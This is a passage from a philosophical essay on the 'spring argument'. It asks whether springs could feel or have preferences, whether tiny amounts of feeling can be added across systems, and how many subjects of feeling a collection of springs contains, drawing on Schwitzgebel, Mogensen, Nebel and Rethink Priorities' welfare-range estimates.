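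Opponents hold that moral status requires consciousness, and some hold that it requires pleasure or pain. Shepherd (2024) writes in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies* that few people think consciousness is unnecessary for moral status, though Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, thinks their number is growing. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda*, all these views can have the same implications for humans and differ only in their implications for other minds.

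### Vulcans and Blobs

The standard test case is Chalmers's "Vulcans", conscious beings who have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping others, but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. If he is right, a being can matter morally even if none of its experiences feels good or bad.

Smithies replies in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for one's own convenience, even though a rainforest matters only because of its effects on other beings. Mogensen answers that even in a world where nobody else values the Vulcans, killing them to give hamsters treats still seems wrong.

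Consciousness alone doesn't seem to explain this. Smithies imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor and has conscious thoughts such as "That is red", but is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. It is hard to see what could be good or bad for a Blob. Smithies concludes that neither Blobs nor Vulcans have moral status. Someone who thinks Vulcans matter and Blobs don't will probably attribute the difference to the Vulcans' goals.

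### The argument with "prefers" in place of "feels"

If having a goal or preference only means tending towards some state, the spring argument applies to goals too. A spring tends towards its rest length, so on this view it has a preference of some strength. If these strengths add, and only the total satisfaction of preferences matters, enough springs outweigh a human being.

This version is stronger than the original in one respect. A hedonist has to find out whether springs feel good or bad, and the pleasures and pains of a freely swinging spring might cancel out. A preference for the rest length goes unsatisfied for as long as something holds the spring away from it. Someone who sleeps on a mattress with a thousand springs frustrates a thousand preferences for eight hours.

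The blogger niplav (2023) complains that most versions of preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasures, do not explain which physical structures have preferences. IanWS addressed this problem in reply to a reader of their 2026 essay *Morality without Consciousness*. IanWS accepted that the essay's trivial definition of preference makes bonsai something akin to torture, presumably because the grower keeps cutting back a tree that tends to grow. IanWS finds some duty to plants intuitive but a duty to a steam engine very odd. IanWS leans towards requiring both a model of the world and "negentropic" goals, meaning goals that run against the general drift towards disorder.

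The condition about disorder excludes a spring, because a spring settles by turning its energy of motion into heat, which is part of the drift toward disorder. It doesn't clearly exclude a refrigerator, which keeps its contents colder than the room, so excluding such machines depends mostly on the condition that a system have a model of the world. A thermostat that learns when its owners come home has a simple model, but the bonsai has no obvious one. The condition that removes duties to steam engines may therefore also remove the duties to plants.

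### Measuring preference and agency

Harsimony (2025), in *Use preferences and agency for ethics, not sentience*, proposes replacing sentience with preferences and agency, which people can test for. A being has preferences if it chooses some states of the world over others. It has agency to the extent that it can bring about the states it prefers in a variety of situations.

For Harsimony, having "more preferences" means being indifferent between fewer things. In Harsimony's example, turtles care only about lettuce and sunshine, while people have opinions about the politics of distant countries. Harsimony doesn't count the intensity of preferences, because an animal that loves bananas makes the same choices as one that is lukewarm about them, if both like apples 10 per cent less than bananas.

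Harsimony places a rock at zero on both scales, but a spring is harder to place. If choosing requires weighing options, a spring never chooses, but the test then depends on what goes on inside the chooser, which is the kind of question Harsimony hoped to bypass. If choosing just means reliably ending up in one state when others were possible, a spring ranks every length it can have. Lengths with less stored energy, ½kx², rank higher, so a stretch of one centimetre ranks above a stretch of two, and the only ties are between equal amounts of stretch and compression. Because the ranking depends only on the spring's length, its score is tiny, but it isn't zero. The spring also has a little agency, since it returns to rest from many starting positions.

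Suppose a spring scores a millionth as high as a human on both preference and agency, and its moral weight is the product of the two scores. Each spring then has a moral weight of 10⁻¹² of a human's, and a trillion springs match one human. Multiplying the scores also means that people who become paralysed lose moral weight because they lose the ability to act. Using the preference score alone avoids that result, but it raises each spring's moral weight to 10⁻⁶, so a million springs match one human. Either way, springs have a small moral weight unless a threshold excludes them, and that threshold would need its own defence.

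Tests of behaviour also have trouble with things that behave like people. Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, discusses Blockhead, an imaginary creature that behaves just like a particular human but finds each response on a stored list. Any test of choices would give the two the same score. Yet Köhler thinks it is clear that we should save the human if a boulder were about to crush one of them. Köhler is writing about robots, but the explanation applies here too. Our judgements about moral status tend to follow our judgements about which things have minds, so a criterion that doesn't mention minds is plausible only if we add assumptions about minds to it.

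### Interests without a mind

In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, the philosopher John Basl distinguishes two kinds of interest. Psychological interests depend on mental capacities, in particular the capacity for attitudes such as liking or minding an experience. A machine that saw colours but had no reaction to them would have no such interests.

Anything organised towards an end has teleo interests. Acid is bad for a maple tree because the tree's parts have ends, such as growing leaves. These ends come from natural selection. A heart is for pumping blood rather than making rhythmic noises because selection favoured pumping. Basl argues that design can also supply ends, so if trees have teleo interests, machines do too.

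A teleo interest requires a purpose, not just a tendency. A wire that fell into a coil by accident has no purpose, even if it behaves exactly like a factory-made spring. The factory spring presumably has one, but it need not be to return to rest. A mattress spring is for holding people up, so a sleeper who compresses it serves its teleo interest while frustrating its preference for returning to rest. Rust would still be bad for the spring, though, and with enough rusting springs, the small harms would again add up to a large total.

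Basl answers that teleo interests are irrelevant to our deliberations in practice. People mostly use artefacts for their intended purposes, so conflicts are uncommon, and when they do arise, legitimate psychological interests take precedence. Someone who doesn't want children may choose sterilisation, even though it stops healthy organs from doing what they are for. Basl also imagines biologists who grow and destroy a million trees to learn something about the origins of plant life. This seems permissible if there are no harmful side effects, though Basl concedes that the example won't persuade anyone who fundamentally disagrees about the value of such research.

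A million trees may be too few to test the point. If each tree's interests weighed 10⁻¹⁵ as much as a human's, a million trees would weigh a billionth as much as a human, and someone who simply added up the interests might approve the experiment too. To block the spring argument, psychological interests must take precedence over any number of teleo interests. The same difficulty affects the view that the interests of unconscious beings count but don't weigh very much, which Mogensen said he finds intuitive in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

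Basl mentions a more decisive option, the view of some philosophers that water is good for a tree only relative to the goal of growing, in a sense that has nothing to do with welfare. On that view, a spring has no welfare to add, and the argument fails at its second step.

### Wanting and believing

Richer accounts of desire also exclude springs at that step. On Robert Stalnaker's definition, which Smithies discusses, people desire something if they are inclined to do whatever would help to achieve it if their beliefs were true. Kagan defines an agent's preferences similarly. The thirsty rat meets this condition, but a spring doesn't because it has no beliefs.

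Someone could argue that a spring has one permanent belief, that contracting leads to rest. Stalnaker defines belief partly in terms of desire, so the spring might then fit the definitions of both. But a belief that nothing could ever change would explain nothing about the spring that the force kx doesn't already explain.

But this kind of desire seems a poor basis for moral status. Many philosophers think that corporations literally have beliefs and aims, yet, as Mogensen remarks, "We do not feel sympathy for Samsung." The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man disposed to turn on any radio that he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear anything and doesn't enjoy turning radios on. His beliefs guide what he does, and Smithies adds that he won't press a button if he thinks it will set off a bomb. Even so, having one more radio on doesn't seem good for him. He is rather like a spring with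 beliefs, and Smithies thinks that making his motives more complex would not change this.

### Adding emotion

Mogensen's solution is to count getting what one wants as a benefit only if the wanting involves a positive emotion or something similar, or at least a disposition to have one. For example, someone who politely leaves the last slice of pizza does what they are most motivated to do, but still makes a sacrifice because the pizza was what appealed to them.

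Mogensen thinks such states might be unconscious. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, happy or angry faces shown too briefly to notice changed how much thirsty people poured and drank, but not how they said they felt. Mogensen also discusses Kagan's story about robots that lack consciousness but make art and raise families. A scientist is about to cut open a small robot when its mother runs up and begs for its life. Kagan takes our reaction to show that agency is enough for moral status. Mogensen thinks we are reacting to the emotion, since corporations have agency too. He gives the case limited weight, because it is hard to picture desperate pleading without picturing someone who feels desperate.

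An emotion that nobody consciously feels has to be defined by something other than how it feels, so the difficulties with functional definitions return. Mogensen cites experiments in which flies saw something like a predator pass overhead. They moved and hopped more with each pass, and took tens of seconds to calm down. A spring pushed in time with its swings also moves more with each push and takes a while to settle. The flies are better candidates for emotion because the passes also affected whether hungry flies stayed at or returned to food, and because an anti-anxiety drug makes flies more willing to explore open spaces. The case for emotion in flies therefore depends on how the state connects with other states and choices, which is close to what Lewis required of feelings in general.

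### Respect for autonomy

In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen defends a basis for moral status that requires neither emotion nor welfare. He describes an agent called Artemis, who reflects rationally, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what to do and acts on them. He argues that if she has no emotions, pleasures or pains, nothing can benefit or harm her, but interfering with her choices could still wrong her. Secretly adding meat to a vegan housemate's stew is wrong even if it improves their health, so we have reasons to respect people's choices besides promoting their welfare.

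A spring makes no judgements, so it fails this test. Addition also becomes less natural, because others owe it to Artemis to leave her choices alone, and that isn't obviously a quantity. But autonomy can't be the only basis for moral status, since babies and many animals matter without it. Mogensen himself thinks welfare is a second basis, and anyone who agrees still has to decide whether a spring has a little welfare.

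### Counting only conscious preferences

The most direct repair is to count only conscious preferences. This excludes springs if they aren't conscious, but the spring argument began with the question of whether they are. If consciousness has a functional definition, a minimal one will include simple systems again. For instance, one might call a preference conscious if the system can pay attention to it, but two neurons were enough for a crude form of attention in the small network of Herzog and colleagues. If consciousness has no functional definition, the repair works by rejecting step 1, which one could do without mentioning preferences.

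The restriction also needs a justification. Mogensen worries that it resembles prejudice, because frustrating a desire would matter in a conscious being but not at all in an unconscious being with the same desire. Smithies answers that a desire gives someone a reason to act only by disposing them to feel pleasure at the thought of what they want. The man with the radios lacks this disposition. This explains why unconscious preferences don't count, but it makes moral status depend on pleasure and displeasure again, and denies moral status to Vulcans as well as springs.

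If moral status requires beliefs, richly connected emotions or rational reflection, the argument stops at its second step. Defining preference as a tendency, or treating preference and agency as matters of degree, still leaves the spring with a small amount of preference or agency in place of its small amount of feeling. Teleo interests have much the same effect for manufactured springs, unless such interests fall outside welfare. But a functionalist can require beliefs for feeling too, as Lewis in effect did, so the switch to preferences isn't what excludes springs. Requiring beliefs also doesn't exclude much more than springs. A robot vacuum cleaner that heads for a doorway its owners have since bricked up is acting on something like a false belief. Anyone who gives its desires even 10⁻¹⁵ of the weight of a human's can repeat the argument with vacuum cleaners.

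## Can feeling come in tiny amounts, and can the amounts be added?

A spring can have 10⁻¹⁵ of a human's feeling only if feeling comes in degrees that lie on a scale with a true zero. For 10¹⁵ such springs to match the human, it must also be possible to add amounts of feeling across separate systems. Many theories of consciousness allow degrees of feeling, but the scale is much harder to construct, and the most promising attempts compare experiences within a single life.

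### Is there a sharp line between feeling and not feeling?

The case for a sharp line starts from what people can imagine. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that any mental state either is conscious or isn't. It definitely feels like something to be only partly awake while going under an anaesthetic, or to barely make out a shape in mist at dusk. Someone who tries to picture a snail halfway between feeling and not feeling pictures either a blank or a dim experience, which is already an experience.

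In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues that there are borderline cases of consciousness, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that a system feels anything. He argues by eliminating three alternatives: that nothing is conscious, that everything is, and that a sharp line divides the systems that are conscious from those that aren't. He finds the first two highly counterintuitive and spends most of his effort arguing against the sharp line.

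Schwitzgebel's main argument against a sharp boundary between conscious and non-conscious systems is that every plausible physical basis for consciousness comes in degrees. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when it becomes widely available to processes such as memory, speech and planning. "Widely" has no exact threshold, and even jellyfish use nerve signals to coordinate the whole body. A gradual cause can still have a sudden effect, as when a beam bends a little under each extra kilogram and then snaps. But when a beam snaps, many things change at once: it cracks loudly, the load falls, and one end can move without the other. Many things don't always change at once when people fall asleep or go under an anaesthetic, and Schwitzgebel sees no obvious jump in fetal development or across animal species either. If consciousness switched on sharply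 while memory, attention and behaviour hardly changed, it would make almost no difference to anything.

However, the line between having no consciousness and having some could be sharp without a big jump, just as someone with a single penny definitely has money. Schwitzgebel calls this the Luminous Penny View, and illustrates it with a visual field that shrinks to a grey dot and then disappears. The spring argument needs something like this view, because it supposes that each spring has a definite but minute amount of feeling. Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to find an animal with so little consciousness. A lizard sees in some detail, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than a grey dot. Ants and snails also sense a good deal. The search for a minimal experience leads down to the thermostat, as it did for Chalmers. Schwitzgebel counts this against the view, but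 a defender of the spring argument could accept that thermostats have minimal experience and extend the claim to springs, which are simpler still.

Schwitzgebel thinks it is incoherent to demand that we imagine a borderline case of consciousness, because we would have to imagine a definite feeling in a case that by definition lacks one. The philosopher Michael Antony has a subtler objection. Anyone who understands "bald" can picture a series of heads with fewer and fewer hairs, some of them borderline, but nobody can picture such a series for consciousness without first assuming a theory of what it consists in. Schwitzgebel replies that this may only reveal a gap in our concept. In 1500, people might have thought that gold shades gradually into lead and that a sharp line separates the living from the lifeless, and the truth turned out to be closer to the reverse. He adds in *Disunity and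 Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that a designer could build an AI system in which information reaches some processes and not others, with no clear point at which it counts as available to the whole system.

Schwitzgebel's argument is persuasive for the more complex functional definitions of feeling, since complex functions nearly always have unclear cases. It is less persuasive for the simplest definition, which a spring clearly meets because it returns when pulled. Anyone who accepts that definition can accept grey areas elsewhere and still say that springs definitely feel.

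### Borderline feelings and faint feelings

Lee and Mankowitz argue in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'* that it makes sense to call one creature "more conscious" than another, which some researchers deny. Whether consciousness really has degrees is a further question. Lee (2023) says in *Degrees of Consciousness* that the answer depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. Conscious creatures vary in many ways, such as how alert they are or how sharply they see, and one needs an account of which variations would make a creature more conscious. One candidate comes from atomism, the view that a whole experience consists of many indivisible ones. Lee thinks it is natural for an atomist to say that a creature is more conscious if its experience contains more of these atoms. He concludes that most theories imply degrees of some kind.

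Having degrees is different from having borderline cases. Motion has degrees because speeds differ, yet anything with a speed above zero is definitely moving. Being a vehicle has borderline cases but not degrees. Schwitzgebel points out that cars, buses and bicycles all seem to be vehicles equally, although a piece of cardboard used as a sled is a borderline case. A faint itch, like slow motion, is weak but definitely there. A lizard with borderline consciousness would be more like the cardboard, and its borderline status would not imply that it has a weak feeling.

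Being a borderline case of feeling is not the same as feeling a small amount, and the difference affects the sum. Forty men with thinning hair, for example, don't count as twenty bald men. Suppose springs are borderline cases, so that each feels 10⁻¹⁵ under some acceptable precise definitions of "feels" and nothing under others. Adding more springs then increases the total under the first definitions but leaves it at zero under the others. Steps 3 and 6 of the spring argument are therefore neither definitely true nor definitely false.

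### Rocks and steam engines

Tomasik thinks mental concepts apply even to rocks, to an extremely small degree. He suggests that the way chemical bonds hold a rock's atoms in place bears a strained resemblance to repressing an emotion. He expects such resemblances to matter only in extreme situations, such as when rocks vastly outnumber minds like ours.

The writer Rob Bensinger doubts that consciousness tails off like this, and compares it to a piston steam engine. Other machines resemble a piston engine, and the concept has no exact boundary, but an engine needs particular parts working together, and there is no smooth path from a rock to an engine. Someone obsessed with steam engines but with no idea how they worked might suppose that everything was an engine to some slight degree. Bensinger thinks people are in roughly that position with consciousness, and that when they can't picture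 its parts, they don't notice how many could be missing.

Tomasik answers that it is unclear how general the concept of feeling should be. A person who points at a piston engine and says they love "that thing" could mean that one engine, all steam engines, or machines in general, especially those most like it. He thinks it is similarly unclear which systems feel.

That may be so, but a million rocks that each slightly resemble an engine still can't pull a train. Tomasik can choose to care about things in proportion to how closely they resemble a human mind, and he can add up those amounts of concern. But the total describes his priorities, while the spring argument claims that the springs feel something. Bensinger's analogy isn't decisive either, since nobody knows which parts consciousness requires, and it might require very few. The analogy does remove the presumption that we should expect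 a gradual decline by default.

### Four meanings of "amount"

Even if a spring definitely feels something, "10⁻¹⁵ of a human's feeling" could refer to the feeling's intensity (how strong it is at a given moment) or its duration. The economist Philip Trammell argues that experiences also have a size. Closing one eye seems to shrink the visual field, and an ache in both arms is worse than an ache in one, even if neither arm hurts more than the single arm did. People often multiply the same figure by the probability that the system feels anything, although that probability is not an amount of feeling.

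Suppose a person has a toothache and an octopus sits in an uncomfortably cold tank. The figures here are invented, and size is relative to the toothache.

| | Person with toothache | Octopus in cold tank |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 8 | 2 |
| Duration in minutes | 5 | 60 |
| Size | 1 | 20 |
| Probability of any feeling | 1 | 0.8 |

The person scores higher on intensity and probability, and the octopus scores higher on duration and size. Multiplying all four gives 40 for the person and 1,920 for the octopus. Leaving out size gives 40 and 96. Leaving out duration as well gives 8 and 1.6, so the person's total is then higher. Multiplying also assumes that doubling the intensity matters exactly as much as doubling the duration, which is far from obvious for severe pain.

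Size matters because a feeling's intensity may be relative to the system that has it. Tomasik points out that stubbing a toe may activate more neural tissue than a fruit fly uses when an electric shock kills it, yet the stubbed toe is trivial to the person, while the shock is the most overwhelming event in the fly's world. Trammell replies that overwhelming a smaller experience is less bad. If Tomasik is right about intensity, a spring stretched almost to breaking point should have a feeling that is intense for a spring, and a figure such as 10⁻¹⁵ would have to come from something other than intensity, perhaps size.

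Suppose the figure is instead a probability, so that there is one chance in 10¹⁵ that each spring feels as much as a human does, and otherwise springs feel nothing. Identical springs presumably either all feel or all don't, so a heap of 10¹⁵ springs almost certainly feels nothing, with a tiny chance that it feels as much as 10¹⁵ people. This is very different from a heap that definitely feels as much as one person, even if some theories of decision-making treat the two alike.

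### What addition requires

In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) asks what would have to be true for one person's welfare to add to another's. A ranking is not enough, because it gives only an order. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks minerals by hardness. Gypsum scores 2, topaz 8 and diamond 10, but this does not mean that diamond is as hard as topaz and gypsum put together. Similarly, someone who knows only that a human feels more than a snail, and a snail more than a spring, has no amounts of feeling to add.

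Adding levels requires a scale with a true zero as well as equal intervals. Adding the temperatures of two rooms at 2°C gives 4°C. In Fahrenheit, each room is at 35.6°, and the sum is 71.2°, which is about 22°C. The results differ because each scale puts its zero in a different arbitrary place. Lengths and masses can be added because zero on their scales means no length or no mass.

A quantity can have a true zero and still not add up when objects are combined. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, but pouring together two buckets of water at 300 kelvin gives water at 300 kelvin. The masses of the water do add, because pouring the buckets together corresponds to adding their masses.

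For length, that operation is laying rods end to end. If ○ stands for the operation, the aim is to give each rod a number u, with larger numbers for longer rods, such that

u(a ○ b) = u(a) + u(b)

Nebel sets out five conditions that make this possible. Any two rods must be comparable in length. If a is at least as long as b, and b at least as long as c, then a must be at least as long as c. When several rods are joined, the way they are grouped must not affect the resulting length. Joining the same rod to both a and b must never change which is longer. No rod may be infinitely longer than another, which is a version of the Archimedean assumption in step 5. If all five hold, zero is the length of whatever makes no difference when added, so only the unit is left to choose. Changing the unit, for example from metres to centimetres, leaves every ratio the same.

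### Laying feelings end to end

The nearest equivalent for feelings is to have one after another. Skyrms and Narens (2019), in *Measuring the hedonimeter*, use time to put pleasure on a scale with a true zero. For example, if one minute of a strong pleasure is as good as three minutes of a mild one, the strong pleasure is three times as intense. Zero is an experience that makes things neither better nor worse, however long it lasts. Klocksiem (2009), in *On the Measurability of Pleasure and Pain*, also starts from such trade-offs to argue that pleasure is a quantity. He thinks many critics confuse whether a quantity exists with whether anyone can measure it reliably.

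Nebel objects that the condition about adding the same thing to both sides implies that the order of a life's parts doesn't matter, so a life that gets steadily better is worth no more than one that gets steadily worse. It also implies that years of training to be an astronaut are worth the same whether or not the person ever flies. These are good objections if welfare includes achievements, but they have little force if only feelings count, and they don't apply to a spring, which has no ambitions.

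The method is difficult to apply to springs when it has to compare different subjects. One of Nebel's proposals is to imagine living several lives in succession and ask how good the whole sequence would be. At a minute per spring, living through 10¹⁵ springs would take about 1.9 billion years. The spring argument would then imply that all those minutes of being a stretched spring are, together, as bad as one minute of human pain. It is hard to assess that claim, or even to know what it would mean for the same subject to be a person and then a spring. Even for a sequence of human lives, Nebel worries that the proposal requires a controversial theory of personal identity.

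Another option is to put the lives side by side in one population. This is easy, but it is less clear what increases as a result. If it is the goodness of the population, the numbers add only if totalism is true, so a critic of totalism has no reason to accept the addition. If it is the amount of welfare the population contains, the proposal assumes that there is such an amount. Nebel gives density as an example of a quantity that doesn't add up this way, since a pile of feathers doesn't contain more density than an anvil, however big the pile is. He also tries combining statements about what is good for each person. That avoids several of these problems, but it needs such demanding assumptions that he remains unsure whether a sum of well-being exists. Knutsson, another philosopher, doesn't believe that pleasure and suffering have enough structure to be summed. Results such as Harsanyi's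 theorem, which represents a ranking of outcomes as a sum of numbers, don't settle whether welfare can be summed, because the numbers need not be amounts of welfare.

A defender of the spring argument could reply that heat can be added across objects even though temperature can't. A lukewarm swimming pool can melt far more ice than a kettle of boiling water, although no part of the pool is hot. Intensity would then be like temperature, and the product of intensity, size and duration would be like heat. This view is coherent, and it fits the idea that springs together feel more than a human without any of them feeling much. But physicists can compare the pool and the kettle by how much ice each melts, and nobody has suggested a similar measure for comparing a heap of springs with a person.

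### One scale for every pleasure and pain

It is also unclear whether all feelings belong on the same scale. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, begins by noting that eating ice cream, being loved and reading a detective story all feel good but don't seem to feel alike. On one theory, they are all pleasures because the person having them wants them to continue, and they can be compared by how strong that desire is.

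If wanting just meant being pulled towards a state, this theory would give springs a scale too. A car's suspension spring can push back with several thousand newtons, far more force than most people use to reach for a piece of cake. Moen rejects the theory for a different reason. People want pancakes because the taste is pleasant, and that explanation would be empty if "pleasant" only meant "wanted". He prefers to treat pleasure and pain as opposite ends of a single dimension along which experiences vary. In his example, someone enjoys four slices of bread, feels neutral about the fifth and sixth, and finds it painful to eat any more. This person's experiences have an order and a natural zero, but that doesn't settle whether a relaxed spring is at zero or isn't on the dimension at all.

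### Edgeworth's unit

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter", an instrument that would trace a person's pleasure from moment to moment. The total over an hour would be the area between the curve and the zero line. He proposed the just noticeable difference, the smallest change a person can detect, as the unit. Psychologists usually measure this for weights or sounds by finding the difference that people identify correctly 75 per cent of the time.

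Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) revive the idea in *Weighted Utilitarianism*, arguing that these limits on what people notice make it possible to compare differences in utility between individuals. Suppose Ann notices 200 steps between a poor meal and a good one, and Bob notices 100. If each step counts equally, the improvement is worth twice as much to Ann as to Bob. An advantage of this method is that one can estimate the number of steps from people's choices alone. But Ann might just be better at noticing differences. A piano tuner notices smaller differences in pitch than most people do, but doesn't necessarily enjoy music more.

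A person may notice no difference between A and B, or between B and C, and yet clearly prefer A to C. Failing to notice a difference therefore doesn't show that the amounts are equal. Measuring rods requires a way to establish that two are equal in length, and that is missing here. One can still count steps, but they have to be used as units without being exactly equal.

The result for a spring depends on what counts as noticing. If a spring notices nothing, it has no steps between its best and worst states, and so no amount of feeling to add. If we assume that it feels something anyway, and that one step is the least anyone can feel, then 10⁻¹⁵ is too small. If the human's feeling spanned 500 steps, 501 springs feeling one step each would exceed it.

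One could also say that a spring notices a difference if it responds differently. The spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre responds to tiny changes. At room temperature, the random motion of its atoms makes its length fluctuate by about 6 × 10⁻¹² metres, and a stretch of two centimetres is around three billion times as large. If each of those differences counted as a step, a single spring would have far more steps than the human. Edgeworth's unit therefore makes a spring worth nothing, a five-hundredth of a human, or millions of humans. Choosing between these answers requires a definition of noticing, which raises the same problem as a definition of feeling.

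### Comparing one subject with another

In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that neither observation nor introspection could show that one person's satisfaction was greater than another's. He repeated a story about an official in India who explained Bentham's utilitarianism to a Brahmin, a member of the highest caste. The Brahmin replied that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins didn't sympathize with the Brahmin and was willing to assume that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction. But he regarded this as an ethical assumption and didn't think he could demonstrate it scientifically.

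In the spring argument, people take the Brahmin's place, with a factor of 10¹⁵ instead of ten. The comparison isn't entirely fair to people, because the evidence against the Brahmin depends on similarity between humans, and a person and a spring have very little in common. Humans have similar nervous systems, the same injuries make them cry out, and the same drugs relieve them. This is good evidence against the Brahmin, though not proof. Klocksiem's distinction applies here too, since one person's pain could be twice as great as another's without anyone being able to establish it.

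Functionalism does give an exchange rate between identical springs, one for one, but that is no use for comparing them with people.

Nebel distinguishes gains and losses in welfare from levels of welfare. We can add gains and losses within a fixed group if we can compare them, for example by knowing that losing a job is twice as bad for Ann as for Bob. We don't need to know how well off either of them is overall. But to decide whether creating another individual would increase the total, we need to know whether its welfare would be above or below zero. Someone deciding whether to make another 10¹⁵ springs would need to know this, and couldn't learn it from the differences between a spring's states.

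### Welfare ranges

The best-known attempt to compare very different animals is a project that the philosopher Bob Fischer led at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It uses each animal's welfare range, which is the distance between the best and worst states the animal can be in, expressed as a fraction of the human range. If a pig's range were 0.5, going from its worst state to its best would be worth half as much as the same change for a human.

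The researchers assumed hedonism and drew up a list of about 90 traits that might bear on how intensely an animal can feel, such as behaviour resembling anxiety or depression. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species. They then used several models to convert the evidence into a range, because nobody knows how much each trait should count, and adjusted the results for the probability that the species feels anything. These are some of the estimates they published in 2023:

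| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Honeybee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

By the median estimates, three chickens or about 500 silkworms have roughly the same combined welfare range as one human. But the estimates are extremely uncertain, and those for shrimp run from zero to slightly more than a human's. A welfare range also describes only the welfare that is possible for an animal, so a contented pig and a suffering pig have the same range.

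Trammell thinks the method leaves out the size of experiences. Surgeons sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, and he and Fischer both accept that this creates two streams of experience. Fischer holds that each stream has about 99 per cent of the original capacity for welfare, so an ice bath would be 1.98 times as bad for the patient as before the operation. But Trammell thinks each experience is about half as big, which brings the total to around 0.99. If he is right, estimates that ignore size may be much too high for small animals.

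Adjusting for brain size can change estimates of welfare range by several orders of magnitude. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human about 86 billion. If welfare range is proportional to the number of neurons, a honeybee's is about 0.00001 of a human's. If it is proportional to the square root of that number, the fraction is about 0.003. Raising the number to the power of one fifth gives about 0.1, which is close to the estimate from Rethink Priorities. No experiment has determined which power is right. All three formulas give zero for a spring, because it has no neurons.

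Using a list of traits works no better for springs. A spring doesn't play or show anything like depression, so it would score zero unless we loosened the descriptions until stretching counted as distress. The traits are evidence of feeling only because they go with feelings in people and because animals share some of the biology behind them. A spring that happened to match a description would not share that biology. A shrimp is also plausibly a single subject, if we set aside the possibility of conscious parts within its brain, while there is no obvious reason to count a coil of wire as one.

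In a simple count of 90 equally important traits, a spring generously credited with one trait would score 1/90, or about 0.011, which is far more than 10⁻¹⁵. To get down to 10⁻¹⁵, one would have to multiply that score by a probability of roughly one in ten trillion that springs feel anything. The result would then be tiny almost entirely because of doubt about whether springs feel at all, and if they do, about ninety springs would match the human.

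## How many subjects of feeling does a collection of springs contain?

A heap of N springs could contain no subjects of feeling, N of them, one, N + 1, or one for every subset of the springs, including the empty one (2ᴺ). For three springs, the answers are 0, 3, 1, 4 and 8. The spring argument assumes N, because step 4 adds one amount per spring. That is the natural answer for a loose heap if a single spring feels anything. But a spring is a poor unit to count, since cutting one in half makes two, and once the springs are linked together there is no agreed rule for where one subject stops and another starts.

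### None

The simplest reason to answer "none" is that a spring lacks whatever function feeling requires. Denying step 3 rules out feeling in loose springs, but not in everything one could build from them. A single neuron presumably feels nothing, yet billions of them make up a human brain. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose computer made of wheels and levers, and an engineer could presumably build one in which springs did the switching. If running the right program were enough for feeling, that machine could feel even if none of its springs did.

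Barnett (2008) gives a much more sweeping reason in *The Simplicity Intuition and Its Hidden Influence on Philosophy of Mind*, arguing that people's ordinary idea of a conscious being requires it to have no parts. A spring consists of atoms, so it doesn't meet this requirement. Neither does a human body, but Barnett explains that when people call a body conscious, they mean that a conscious being occupies it. Anyone can imagine waking up in Paul McCartney's body, but it makes no sense for a desk to swap bodies with a chair. Barnett doesn't claim that the ordinary idea is true. Anyone who thinks that the brain itself feels has to reject it, and then can't use it to deny that springs feel.

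### One for each spring

Suppose instead that each spring feels something. A spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, pulled with a force of 10 newtons, stretches by 0.1 metres and stores ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 joules. If the spring is cut in half, each half has half as many coils and so is twice as stiff, at 200 newtons per metre. Pulled with the same force, each half stretches by 0.05 metres and stores ½ × 200 × 0.05² = 0.25 joules.

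| | Whole spring | Two halves added together |
|---|---|---|
| Number of springs | 1 | 2 |
| Stretch | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| Stored energy | 0.5 J | 0.5 J |
| Force | 10 N | 20 N |
| Squared stretch | 0.01 m² | 0.005 m² |

If feeling is proportional to force, cutting the spring in half doubles the total feeling. If it is proportional to squared stretch, the cut halves the total, and if it is proportional to stretch or energy, the total stays the same. Cutting the spring into ten equal pieces would multiply the summed force by ten and divide the summed squared stretch by ten.

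Cutting the spring in half changed very little inside the steel. Before the cut, the top half was already stretched by 0.05 metres and pulling on the bottom half with a force of 10 newtons. If the top half has its own feeling after the cut, it is hard to see why it didn't have one before. If the halves are hooked together end to end, they behave exactly like the original spring, so counting by behaviour gives one subject again, while counting pieces of metal still gives two.

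Two weaker springs side by side, each with a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, can also replace the original. Under the same load, each stretches by 0.1 metres and pulls with 5 newtons. This time the total force is unchanged, while the total stretch and the total squared stretch both double. Of the measures in the table, only energy has the same total however one divides the spring.

That makes energy an attractive measure for anyone who wants the amount of feeling not to depend on how they count. But the steel also contains thermal energy, and warming a 50-gram spring by one degree adds about 25 joules, fifty times what the stretch stored. A defender of the energy measure would need to explain why the energy of a stretch is felt and the energy of warmth isn't. Answering that a stretched spring pulls back would make force the measure again.

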